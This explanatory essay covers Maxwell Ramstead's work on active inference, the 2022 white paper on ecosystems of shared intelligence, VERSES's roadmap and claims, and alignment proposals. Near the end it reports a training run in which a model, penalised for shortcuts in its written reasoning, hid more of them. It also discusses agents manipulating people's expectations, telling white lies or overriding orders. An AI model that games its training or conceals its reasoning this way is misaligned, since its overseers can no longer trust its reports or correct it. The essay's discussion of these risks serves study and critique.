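# Maxwell Ramstead on active inference and ecosystems of shared intelligence

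## Who is Maxwell Ramstead, and what is active inference?

Maxwell J. D. Ramstead is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who works on active inference, a theory that treats perception, learning and action as one process of inference. The theory grew out of the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London (UCL). Ramstead's proposals about AI attract discussion because they differ from the approach most large laboratories have taken. In the 2022 white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and eighteen colleagues argued that advanced AI should grow as a network of people and machines that share parts of their models of the world, and that adding data and parameters to one system would not be enough.

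Ramstead took his doctorate in philosophy at McGill University in Montreal, where he also belonged to a psychiatry division that studies culture. Early on, he studied how people learn a culture when nobody teaches them most of it. *Cultural Affordances* (Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer, 2016) built on the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that depends both on a thing and on the abilities of whoever meets it. An unpaved road affords walking to a creature with legs, while a red light affords stopping only to someone who understands what other people expect at red lights. On this account, people learn affordances of the second kind through shared practices that direct their attention. *Thinking through other minds* (Veissière, Constant and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include Ramstead and Friston, restated the idea as a claim that people learn a culture by inferring what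 others expect. Both papers are theoretical, and they can be read as early steps toward the later plan for machines that share a model with their users.

In his thesis, *Have we lost our minds?* (2019), Ramstead recalls meeting Friston in May 2016. Friston became one of his supervisors, and Ramstead joined Friston's centre at UCL. By May 2022 he also had a post at VERSES, a Los Angeles company. The Pari Center's *Maxwell Ramstead* gives his title there as Senior Director of Research. Also in May 2022, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues set out the physics behind the theory in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), with Friston as last author.

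By February 2025 Ramstead had moved to Noumenal Labs, a company that applies active inference to robotics. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's design principles. He was still its co-founder, and an honorary research fellow at UCL, when he gave the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) in September. Though he is a proponent of Friston's principle, he wrote in his abstract for the lecture that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". People have offered the principle as a physics, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and Ramstead finds it hard to see how all of this could be true at once.

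### Boundaries and models

The principle he had in mind is the free energy principle, which starts with a question far from AI: what does it take for anything to persist as something separate from its surroundings? Friston's answer is that it maintains a boundary, and that we can describe what is inside the boundary as modelling what is outside.

The boundary is statistical and goes by the name of a Markov blanket. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, an editorial that Ramstead co-wrote, divide the world into external states $\eta$, internal states $\mu$, and the sensory and active states that lie between them. Sensory and active states together make up the blanket, $b$. The defining property is

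$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)$$

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Friston and colleagues give the example of air temperature, which acts directly on a person's skin but not on the internal organs.

Internal states can then be described both as physical states and as standing for a probability distribution over what is outside. Bayesian mechanics connects the two descriptions mathematically, so that a physical change inside the system counts as a change of belief. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) says that internal states "can often be described as encoding beliefs" about external ones, which is a weaker claim than saying the system has beliefs in the everyday sense. Friston and colleagues extend the description to a rock, whose interior "knows" that its surroundings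 are below the melting point of rock, though they add that a rock is not an agent.

A description that fits rocks cannot tell an engineer how to build something clever, and the same authors concede that active inference is silent on how any particular system should carry out its inferences. Critics also dispute how much Markov blankets explain. But the calculations below need neither the blanket nor the physics. They need only a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes $s$ and observations $o$:

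$$p(o, s) = p(o \mid s)\, p(s)$$

The prior $p(s)$ describes what the agent expects before it observes anything. The likelihood $p(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of each observation under each possible cause. Summing the joint probabilities over all causes gives $p(o)$, the model evidence, which is high when the model makes the observation likely. Friston and colleagues define intelligence as self-evidencing, which means gathering evidence for one's own model. An agent can do this by revising its beliefs about the present situation (perception), revising the slower-changing parameters of its model (learning), or acting so that it gets the observations it expects.

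### Variational free energy, with an elephant

The white paper illustrates this with a story in which you are locked in a large dark room. You feel your way around, touch what seem to be a tail, some legs and eventually a trunk, and conclude that you are in there with an elephant. The story has no numbers, so the ones that follow are only examples.

Suppose the prior probability that a room holds an elephant is 0.5, and you touch something long and leathery. The probability of that touch is 0.8 if there is an elephant and 0.2 if there isn't, since a coiled fire hose feels somewhat similar. The model evidence is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the surprise of the touch is its negative logarithm, −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an elephant rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

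With two possible causes anyone can do this on paper. With thirty yes-or-no questions about the room there are more than a billion combinations to sum over, and exact inference soon becomes hopeless. Variational inference gets round the sum. The agent takes an approximate belief $q(s)$ of some manageable form and adjusts it to make one quantity, the variational free energy, as small as possible:

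$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(o \mid s)]$$

The first term is complexity. It measures how far the belief has moved from the prior ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). The second is accuracy, the average log probability that the belief gives to what actually happened. Here are three beliefs you might hold after the touch:

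| Belief that there is an elephant | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (Bayes' answer) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

Keeping the belief at 0.5 costs nothing in complexity but explains the touch badly. Jumping to certainty explains it best, and pays so much in complexity that in this example it comes out exactly as poor as not moving at all. The minimum lies at 0.8, where free energy equals the surprise, 0.693. It can never go lower, because

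$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)]$$

and a divergence is never negative. So free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and the gap (0.223 in the first row) measures how wrong the approximate belief still is.

A second touch of the same kind shows how evidence for a model accumulates. If the two touches are independent given what is in the room, the second raises the belief from 0.8 to about 0.94. It is also less surprising than the first, at 0.386, because you now partly expect it.

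All of this is approximate Bayesian statistics and is not specific to brains or to Ramstead. Parr and colleagues describe how Friston used the same free energy to compare rival models of brain-imaging data. For AI, Friston and colleagues draw on the complexity term in free energy. A system that optimises only for accuracy tends to fit the noise in its data and fail on new cases, while one that minimises free energy is also penalised for every departure from its prior.

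### Why such an agent looks for information

An agent can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or by acting to change what it observes. Parr and colleagues cite an influential account of movement along these lines, in which a motor command is a prediction about what the body will feel, and reflexes make the prediction come true.

Planning needs something further. Free energy is a function of an observation, and an agent that is choosing among plans has not made the observations yet. So the theory scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, an average over the outcomes the plan might bring. With $\tilde p(o)$ for the distribution of outcomes that the agent prefers, and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, one common form is

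$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]$$

The first term is risk, the mismatch between the outcomes that the agent expects and those it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew its cause. Rearranging the same quantity gives

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)]\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln \tilde p(o)]$$

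The first term is expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change, and the second is expected value. Both have a minus sign, so the best plan (the one with the lowest $G$) is one the agent expects to provide a lot of information and lead to outcomes it prefers.

Before the first touch in the dark room, you can reach out or stand still. If you stand still, you will feel nothing whether or not there is an elephant, so the expected information gain is 0. If you reach out, it is 0.193. You will reach out if you have no preference among the possible sensations, but stand still if you dislike reaching out by more than 0.193 on the scale of log preference. The expected gain from reaching out also shrinks as you learn. It is 0.126 at a belief of 0.8 and only about 0.045 at 0.94, so an agent of this kind loses interest in a question as it settles it.

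The step that produces this curiosity seems to be more of a choice than Friston and colleagues imply when they call the curiosity an "existential imperative", as though it followed from merely persisting. Parr and colleagues, including Ramstead, describe the treatment of planning as an "additional move" beyond the reflex-like behaviour above. The arithmetic also depends heavily on the agent's preferences, and a strong enough liking for stillness keeps the agent in the dark.

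A recent simulation suggests that an active inference agent can be curious without being adventurous. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno Bote (2026) put two kinds of agent into small simulated worlds with uncertain food sources. One kind had no preferences and acted to keep as many future paths of states and actions open as it could. It moved between looking for food and exploring the different sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs. The active inference agents mostly stayed around a single food source, where both the information and the food were good. The formula rewards this behavior, and the settings were minimal, so the result does not count against the theory.

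### Preferences as prior beliefs

Most AI work on choosing actions uses reinforcement learning, in which the designer specifies a reward and the system learns to obtain it. Active inference has no separate reward. The agent's preferences are part of its generative model, as prior beliefs about which outcomes it will encounter. Friston and colleagues describe these preferences as how likely it is that "this would happen to me". One might say that a fish expects to be in water and acts to make that happen.

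These beliefs can be more or less precise. Friston and colleagues give not being eaten as an example of a precise preference, and coffee over tea in the morning as a loose one. Together, an agent's preferences define what kind of thing it is. Acting well means satisfying many constraints adequately at the same time, whereas a reward-maximiser makes a single number as high as possible.

Reward-based learning is then a special case in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and is nearly indifferent among all the others. Friston and colleagues identify this case with Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps track of its own uncertainty. If preferences take the form $\tilde p(o) \propto e^{r(o)}$ for some reward $r$, the value term in $G$ becomes expected reward, because $\ln \tilde p(o)$ is $r(o)$ minus a constant. When nothing remains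 to learn, the information term vanishes and the agent only maximises reward.

The translation also works in the other direction, though the white paper emphasizes this less. Any set of preferences over outcomes, however rich, defines a reward, $\ln \tilde p(o)$. So the mathematical difference between many constraints and one number is smaller than the prose suggests. An ordinary reward on outcomes cannot supply the information term, because that term depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens to it. Moving the preferences into the model also doesn't settle what they should be. Mylonas and Moreno Bote call specifying them a key component of active inference, and for an artificial agent, somebody still has to write them down or find a way for the agent to learn them.

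## What is an ecosystem of shared intelligence, and how far did it get?

In the 2022 white paper, an ecosystem of shared intelligence is a network of people, robots, sensors and software agents that exchange beliefs about a world they model in partly the same way. All twenty authors gave VERSES's research lab as an affiliation, and Ramstead, listed second after Friston, is the corresponding author. They argued that both human-level AI and superintelligence would probably emerge from such a network. They published the paper in December 2022 and revised it in January 2024.

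Friston and colleagues argue mainly from biology, pointing out that intelligent things tend to consist of parts that are themselves somewhat intelligent. Brains consist of neurons, and a school of fish can sense a gradient of light across a wide area although each fish detects only the light where it is. They also argue that each person has lived a different life and so knows something nobody else does, and that a network can draw on this knowledge only if its members stay different from one another. They say that most AI systems have to learn from scratch how to divide the world into things, and then cannot pass on what they have learned.

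The biological examples show that groups can do things their members cannot, but not that a single system must stall. A school of fish cannot reason mathematically, and the authors themselves treat that ability as one that only very complex systems, such as human beings, have. They also admit an exception to the point about sharing in a footnote. Developers can copy a large trained network and adapt the copies, which all start with the same knowledge. The authors set this aside as "not obviously relevant" to agents that update one another in real time. It seems more relevant than that, since copying is an easy way to give many agents a shared model.

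### Six people and an elephant

Friston and colleagues explain the mechanism by going back to the dark room. This time five friends are in there with you, spread around the walls, and you all call out what you feel. You quickly agree that there is an elephant, because evidence that one person would have to collect touch by touch arrives from six places at once.

In the earlier example, each independent touch multiplies the odds of an elephant by 4, so the probability was 0.80 after one touch and 0.94 after two. Six people who touch it at once reach odds of 4,096 to 1, a probability of 0.9998, in the time one person takes to reach 0.80.

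The authors say this is not quite the same as one brain with twelve hands, because six people can pool their evidence only if they share enough of a model to understand each other. They need a common idea of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and words for them. Each person also has to separate what depends on where they are standing from what is true for everyone. "Thin and hairy" and "thick and bendy" seem to contradict each other until you realise that they describe opposite ends of the animal.

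A factor graph makes this precise. It is a drawing of a generative model as a network, in which each node is a factor, one of the probability distributions that multiply together to give the whole model. For the dark room, let $s$ stand for what is in the room, $w_i$ for where person $i$ is standing and $o_i$ for what that person feels. One simple model is

$$p(s, w, o) = p(s)\prod_{i=1}^{6} p(w_i)\, p(o_i \mid s, w_i)$$

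We can cut the graph into six pieces, one per person. Each piece contains that person's private factors (where I am, what I feel) and a copy of the factor they all share (what is in the room). Messages within a piece are one agent updating its own beliefs, and messages between pieces are communication. The mathematics is the same for both, so Friston and colleagues can describe a brain and a society with one diagram. In principle, any agent in such a graph could see, at second hand, everything that any other agent sees.

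The messages carry the few numbers that specify a probability distribution, so each claim always comes with the sender's uncertainty. Suppose one of your friends is wearing thick gloves, and a touch through gloves multiplies the odds by only 1.5. That friend's report should raise your probability from 0.80 to 0.86, while a bare-handed report should raise it to 0.94. If all you heard was "elephant", you couldn't tell which kind of report it was. Each message must also identify the shared factor it concerns and where it came from, and the authors look to the Spatial Web, a proposed network standard, to supply the addresses.

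An agent can't listen to everyone, so it has to choose what to attend to. Friston and colleagues have it pick the message with the largest expected information gain, the same quantity that explains why a person reaches out to feel their way in the dark. They say this problem is solved "in principle," at least in the simple case.

This arithmetic works only if the evidence is independent. Suppose the second person has touched nothing and merely repeats what you said. If you count the message as new evidence, your confidence rises to 0.94 when only 0.80 is warranted. If all five friends repeat it and you count each message, your confidence reaches 0.9998 from a single touch, which puts the chance of being wrong at about one in 4,000 when it should be one in five.

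Belief propagation, the standard method for passing messages on such graphs, has a partial remedy. A message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour contributed, so two people can't become certain by repeating each other's evidence. But this fails when messages travel in a loop. If you tell Ann, Ann tells Bob, and Bob tells you, the evidence from your own touch seems to be Bob's. The method guarantees exact answers only on graphs without loops, and real social networks have many loops. Labelling messages would help if the label recorded where the evidence first came from. The white paper proposes something closer to a label for the immediate sender, by analogy with the way neurons receive inputs from particular places in the brain.

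In *Federated inference and belief sharing* (2024), Friston, Ramstead and others simulated a small case that suits the method well. Three agents watch for a visitor that may be a predator, and each can see only about a third of the horizon. They tell each other where the visitor is, whether it is near or far, and whether it seems friendly. Since their views barely overlap, each has something new to say. But they announce their current beliefs, which already include whatever they have heard from the others. Listeners who treated every announcement as fresh evidence could make the same mistake as the people in the dark room.

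### How curious agents form echo chambers

Agents who prefer certain partners may form "echo chambers", according to a footnote in the white paper that cites a simulation from earlier the same year. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), which Ramstead co-authored, modelled something like a very small Twitter. At every step, each agent posts one of two hashtags and reads one neighbour's post. From the posts it reads, it infers what its neighbours believe and which of two competing ideas is true.

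By default, an agent assumes that a hashtag matches its author's belief 73% of the time. The modellers then biased each agent to assume that posts are more reliable when the author believes the true idea. By their formula, the 73% becomes about 80% at the weakest bias in their main experiments and about 98% at the strongest. An agent doesn't know which idea is true, so it goes by its own opinion, and neighbours who agree with it look like better sources. It turns to them because it wrongly expects them to be the most informative, not because it is trying to avoid disagreement.

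In one test, a single agent had two neighbours on opposite sides, each repeating one hashtag forever. When its bias was strong, the agent became certain of one idea, most likely that of the neighbour it happened to read first.

The main experiments used random networks of 15 agents, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. Polarisation was the gap between the agents' strongest and weakest belief in the first idea at the end of a run. When any two agents had only a 20% chance of a link, populations could split at every strength of bias. Agents in denser networks tended to agree, although a strong enough bias could still split most runs when the chance of a link was 80%. Polarisation rose further when agents formed a habit of returning to neighbours they had read before. Overall, network density affected polarisation more than bias did.

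It is unclear how agents are affected by believing that their neighbours are fickle. Albarracin and her co-authors expected agents with this belief to keep checking on all their neighbours, and so to be less likely to split. In their results, they report more polarisation among these agents when the bias was weaker, and no clear effect when it was stronger. Yet in their discussion they conclude that the belief counteracts polarisation.

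These simulations have other limitations. The modellers built the bias in. Neither idea was true, and the agents had no evidence except each other's posts, so we can't tell whether contact with reality would break up an echo chamber. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that a wide gap in beliefs doesn't establish that the like-minded agents were linked to each other, as the word "chamber" implies.

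Still, an agent in the model can faithfully follow expected information gain and get stuck if it is wrong about who is informative. The problem of choosing messages therefore seems less solved than the white paper suggests. The white paper also says that a higher-level intelligence depends on sparse connections among its parts, but in the model sparse networks were the most likely to split. Fifteen agents are far too few for predicting how a planetary network would behave, but anyone designing one would have to find a density of connections that keeps its members different without dividing them into camps.

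### Sharing expectations

The people in the dark room only have to agree on what is there now, but people who act together also need to anticipate what happens next, including what the others will do. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024, with Ramstead as last author) addresses this problem. "Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for the implicit sense, rather than an explicit forecast, of what is about to come, such as the next note of a tune you know. In active inference terms, the paper locates protention in the slowly learned parameters of an agent's model rather than in its moment-to-moment beliefs.

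People share protentions when similar experience has taught them to expect the same things. If you see someone in a white coat near a hospital, you will probably take them for a doctor, even if you have never worn such a coat, and you can assume that the coat means the same to them. Surroundings also help people form the same expectations. A path that walkers have worn across a park leads the next walker the same way.

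In the formal part, each agent predicts the actions of every member of the group and how the environment will respond to all of them together, whereas the standard set-up has one agent and an environment that responds to it. The authors then use sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local descriptions fit together into a single one. Roughly, the descriptions must agree wherever they overlap, as neighbouring pages of a road atlas do. Combining the agents' views in this way gives what the authors call a "consensus topos", a mathematical object that represents the world as the group understands it.

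This is a language for describing agreement that could help anyone specify what a group of agents has in common, but it doesn't explain how agents come to agree. The gluing works only where the agents' views already match on the overlaps, and the views of the polarised agents in the 2022 simulations didn't match on the one question they were asking.

### Stages and dates

The white paper ends with a roadmap of five stages, S0 to S4. S0 is the AI of its day, and the other four have a status and a timeframe:

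| Stage | What the system does | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Maps inputs to outputs so as to optimise a fixed measure of value, as in deep learning | – | – |
| S1, sentient | Holds beliefs about the world, and acts to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting, as well as what will happen | Established | 1 year |
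| S3, sympathetic | Recognises the perspective and dispositions of its users, of other agents and of itself | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Forms a collective with people and other agents of the S3 kind | Aspirational | 8 years |

The authors use "sentient" to mean only "responsive to sensory impressions" and say they don't mean conscious. They equate S2 with what the public calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. S4 corresponds roughly to superintelligence.

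It is unclear whether the deadlines count from December 2022 or from the January 2024 revision. The first date puts them in mid-2023 and at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2030. The second puts them about thirteen months later, with S3 due in January 2026 and S4 in January 2032. One of the table's notes cites a 2023 journal article, so the authors probably edited at least that note after the first version.

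The bigger difficulty is knowing what would count as reaching S2. Friston and colleagues define S2 by the way a system plans, and a proof of principle by working software. A simulated agent in a tiny maze could satisfy both. This is how the table can list the proof of principle for AGI as already established, citing a 2017 paper, when no machine of that time came close to human abilities. The year allowed for S2 makes more sense as a date for deployment at scale, which they illustrate with robotics and with message passing over the web. By that standard they were too optimistic, since a year after the first version VERSES was still describing its work on scaling up as in progress.

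The table also marks the theory behind S4 as established, which seems generous. *As One and Many*, a 2025 paper on groups that behave as single agents, introduces a method for recovering the generative model of such a group, and its authors knew of no earlier work that had done this. Friston and colleagues themselves leave open whether a network of the S4 kind would amount to a new, collective mind.

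### What VERSES claimed

On December 19, 2023, VERSES took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*, addressed to the board of OpenAI. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with the right values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, VERSES said that it qualified. It reported "a significant internal breakthrough" that made active inference practical at scale, with agents "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning with far less data.

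The company's other statements were more careful. In a press release on the same day, VERSES (2023) said that its agents "may soon be able to" match and surpass deep learning. The release also included a routine warning to investors that the evidence for its claims might prove inaccurate. VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* then explained that the breakthrough was "the development of active inference at scale", and that much of the work was unfinished. It described preliminary results as promising and said the company would publish them over the following year.

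So the letter claimed to have achieved what the other two documents described as a prospect. Its use of the charter was also strange, because the clause applies to a project that is close to AGI, and the letter conceded that VERSES was "still in the early stages". The follow-up article argued that AI research should aim for shared intelligence rather than AGI, if AGI means one centralised system. The results it promised were matching deep learning on industry benchmarks and learning from less data. Those are worthwhile aims, but neither would have brought the company to S3, where a system has to understand the people it works with.

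Only Gabriel René, the chief executive and a co-author of the white paper, signed the letter. Ramstead was still publishing under the company's name in March 2024, but the letter is an advertisement by his employer, not a statement of his own views. VERSES later published results, notably for a game-playing system called AXIOM in 2025. In January 2026, when S3 was due on the later count, the company halved its staff. Its founders resigned in February, and in June it decided to end its AI research.

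Ramstead had left VERSES by February 2025. S4 is not due for another four or five years, and the company behind the roadmap is no longer trying to build it. That makes the timetable hard to believe, because the dates assumed that somebody would be doing the work. The end of VERSES doesn't show that agents cannot share beliefs in the way the white paper describes, since a company can run out of money or customers even when its science is sound.

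## Would shared models and protocols make AI aligned and governable?

A network whose members share beliefs well could still work against some of the people in it. Friston and colleagues address this danger in the white paper's ethics section, where they discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. They treat alignment as part of a broader capacity that they call sympathetic intelligence. Roughly, they argue that an agent that shares parts of your generative model can work out how things look from your perspective, and that the two of you can then predict each other's actions and act together. In their view, the AI of the time couldn't do this, and shared models would in effect give it a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others.

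They add that the members must stay different from one another, unlike the ants in a colony, most of which are replaceable copies. They also warn that a network could settle into a bad but stable state, either by losing its diversity of perspectives or by coming to resemble predators and prey. The predator comparison weakens their argument more than they seem to notice, since a successful predator is very good at predicting its prey.

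### Agreeing on the facts

Suppose one of your five friends in the dark room is a poacher. You share a model of elephants and exchange honest reports, and you both end up 99.98% sure that an elephant is there. But he wants to kill it for its ivory, and you want it to live. Every accurate message you send helps him, and the better he understands you, the more easily he can mislead you.

A defender can reply that in active inference preferences belong to the generative model too, as prior beliefs about what will happen, so agents that shared a whole model would want the same things. Whether sharing aligns agents then depends on which parts of the model they share. A shared idea of a trunk or a leg won't change what the poacher wants. Copying preferences can also create conflict. A robot that picked up your liking for coffee in the morning would compete with you for the last cup, but you need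 one that prefers *you* to have the coffee. And agents that shared all their preferences would lose some of the diversity that Friston and colleagues want to protect. So somebody has to choose which preferences everyone should share. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their approach raises questions of authority and possible abuses of power, but they don't say who would make that choice.

Simulations led by one of the white paper's co-authors support the objection. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from the history of play. A number $\lambda$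 between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the agent gives its partner's points relative to its own.

For an agent that looks only one round ahead, we can work out the effect of $\lambda$ by hand. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $q$, then cooperating beats defecting by

$$5\lambda - 1 - q$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is negative for every $q$, so no improvement in prediction could make the agent cooperate. In the simulations, pairs with $\lambda = 0$ almost never cooperated, whether or not they learned about their partners as they played. When the two agents gave each other equal weight, both cooperated in about 5% of rounds at $\lambda = 0.2$, 53% at 0.4 and 99% at 0.7.

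An agent with this concern for its partner ($\lambda = 0.6$) kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected, and earned an average of 4.99 points less per round than the partner, where the largest possible gap is 5. Under the formula, the agent has the strongest reason to cooperate when $q$ is 0, because cooperating then loses it one point and gains its partner four. A selfish person could easily exploit an AI with this kind of unconditional concern.

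The experiment left out the hardest part of alignment, because the agents already knew each other's payoffs and the experimenters chose $\lambda$. The main comparison also used short-sighted agents. Against a partner that simply copies the agent's last move, an agent with $\lambda = 0.3$ cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95% when it looked two. Even a wholly selfish agent should cooperate with such a partner if it looks two rounds ahead, because it gives up at most 2 points in one round and gains 4 in the next. Good behaviour towards people who can retaliate is therefore weak evidence that an agent cares about them, and an agent with a good model of those people would know when they can't retaliate.

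Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should give the same result. They think active inference contributes a common scale for trading off an agent's own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of learning more about the partner.

### Learning what people want

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Friston co-wrote with a different group that did not include Ramstead, gives preferences a larger place in the argument. It proposes that an AI should infer another agent's whole world model, including its preferences, from what that agent sees and does. The AI would then know what the other agent wants as well as what it believes, and could act accordingly. An AI that was unsure would ask first, since expected free energy favours plans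 that resolve ambiguity. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar on a small scale when they look for the generative model that best explains a patient's choices.

The authors define an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its model, $\ln p(o)$, and harm as the negative of that, which makes harm the same quantity as surprise. To be aligned with you is to behave as your model says things should go. By itself this is a weak condition, and they point out that a rock at rest meets it without being any help. So they sketch a version of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. The robot scores each plan $\pi$ by

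$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(h \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{q(h \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid h)]\big]$$

where $h$ is the harm to a person and the preferred distribution $\tilde p(h)$ puts most of its probability on little or no harm. The second term makes the robot find out how the person is doing. This takes care of the last cup of coffee, because the robot's preference is about how *you* fare. Da Costa and colleagues expect such a robot to learn obedience as well, since disobeying people surprises them and so counts as harming them.

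The definition of harm seems to be the weak point. Suppose your model gives a probability of 0.9 to spending the evening with friends and 0.1 to spending it alone. An evening alone then does you 2.30 units of harm, which is −ln 0.1. A machine could reduce the harm of the same evening to 0.11 units by persuading you to expect solitude with a probability of 0.9. A defender could answer that the desire for company is more deeply held than a forecast of it, and that people don't give it up so easily. But the definition uses one probability for both the desire and the forecast, and the paper also allows preferences to change with experience.

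Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult. If you stand still in the dark room, an observer can't tell from that alone whether you dislike touching things or are already sure what is there. Asking you would help, provided the machine has no reason to steer your answer.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that empathy alone "does not guarantee benevolence or safety", because a competitor can use a good model of other people to manipulate or deceive them. Even a benevolent agent might tell white lies, or override people's orders for their own good, so Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand what is good for people. They also say that nobody has yet built agents that can learn world models that differ in structure from their own. The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) likewise calls for people and AI agents to have adequate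 theories of mind for each other, but treats ethical training from the beginning as a separate requirement.

Some critics doubt that the underlying theory would help much with this. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology. He grants that this doesn't make it wrong, since a proved theorem is also a tautology. But if the principle holds for everything that persists, it holds for a harmful AI as much as for a helpful one. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a defender finds none of his arguments strong enough to justify giving up the principle. But the defender thinks active inference is "already doomed as a general theory of agency", and expects it to remain useful as Newtonian mechanics has.

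Beren Millidge, another of the white paper's co-authors, concludes in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) that active inference and reinforcement learning are so close that algorithms carry over from one to the other. If so, active inference also shares the difficulty of specifying what an agent should want. Millidge sees some promise for alignment in the Bayesian side of the theory. He traces many of the failures that people fear to an AI being too certain about its goal, and argues that an AI that tracked its uncertainty properly would pursue its goal less extremely. This may be the most useful thing active inference offers for alignment, but other Bayesian methods offer it too, and it helps only if the agent considers a goal close to the right one.

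### Can people inspect the model?

In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023), Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, with Ramstead as last author, argue that if an AI had the wrong preferences, people might catch the mistake by reading them. Neural networks are hard to audit because training adjusts their parameters without producing an account of what those parameters mean. In the proposed design, each factor of the generative model has an explicit label, so an auditor could look up what the agent believed about its situation, how confident it was, what it expected each action to lead to, which outcomes it preferred and how it scored each plan. If an agent in the dark room reached out a hand, an auditor would find in its records a belief of 0.5 that there was an elephant, an expected information gain of 0.193, and no dislike of reaching out large enough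 to outweigh that gain.

The agent would also report on itself. Its model would have three levels. The lowest chooses outward actions, the middle takes the lowest level's conclusions as data and directs attention, and the top keeps track of where attention is. This gives the agent beliefs about its own beliefs, which a language model would put into ordinary sentences for the user.

As a proof of concept, Albarracin and colleagues cite a 2019 simulation of an agent that reported its emotional states. They ran no experiment of their own, which leaves open whether an auditor could use such a model to predict or correct what a complicated system does. They expect the reader to be "fluent in the operation of such models", which excludes most users. The labels may also be a problem, because Da Costa and colleagues want agents to discover the structure of the world for themselves, and a factor that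 an agent has discovered doesn't come with a name. The language model that writes the explanations is itself a black box, as Albarracin and colleagues admit, and could describe a decision wrongly.

An auditor could at least compare what an active inference agent says with its underlying beliefs and scores. That would be an advantage over relying on a language model's account of its own reasoning, which may not match what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers who trained an active inference agent's language interface to give explanations that people liked might well get a similar result. An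 auditor could still check those explanations against the underlying beliefs and scores, as long as these actually drove the agent's behaviour.

### What the Spatial Web standard governs

Friston and colleagues rely on the Spatial Web to govern a network of agents from many makers, because being able to read one agent's model would not be enough. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, numbered the project P2874 and published the resulting standard as IEEE (2025) 2874-2025.

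If a delivery drone is due to land on a hospital roof, for example, the standard provides a common vocabulary for describing the drone, the roof and the landing, and a way to ask what is inside a given region of space. Digital credentials establish who operates the drone and which devices, places and data it may use. A contract that people can read and machines can carry out sets the terms of the landing. In most systems, programmers write such rules into the code of each application. The standard's Hyperspace Modeling Language puts them in the shared description, next to the things they apply to, according to the presentation *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*. The standard's identity scheme follows existing web standards for identifiers and credentials that need no central registry.

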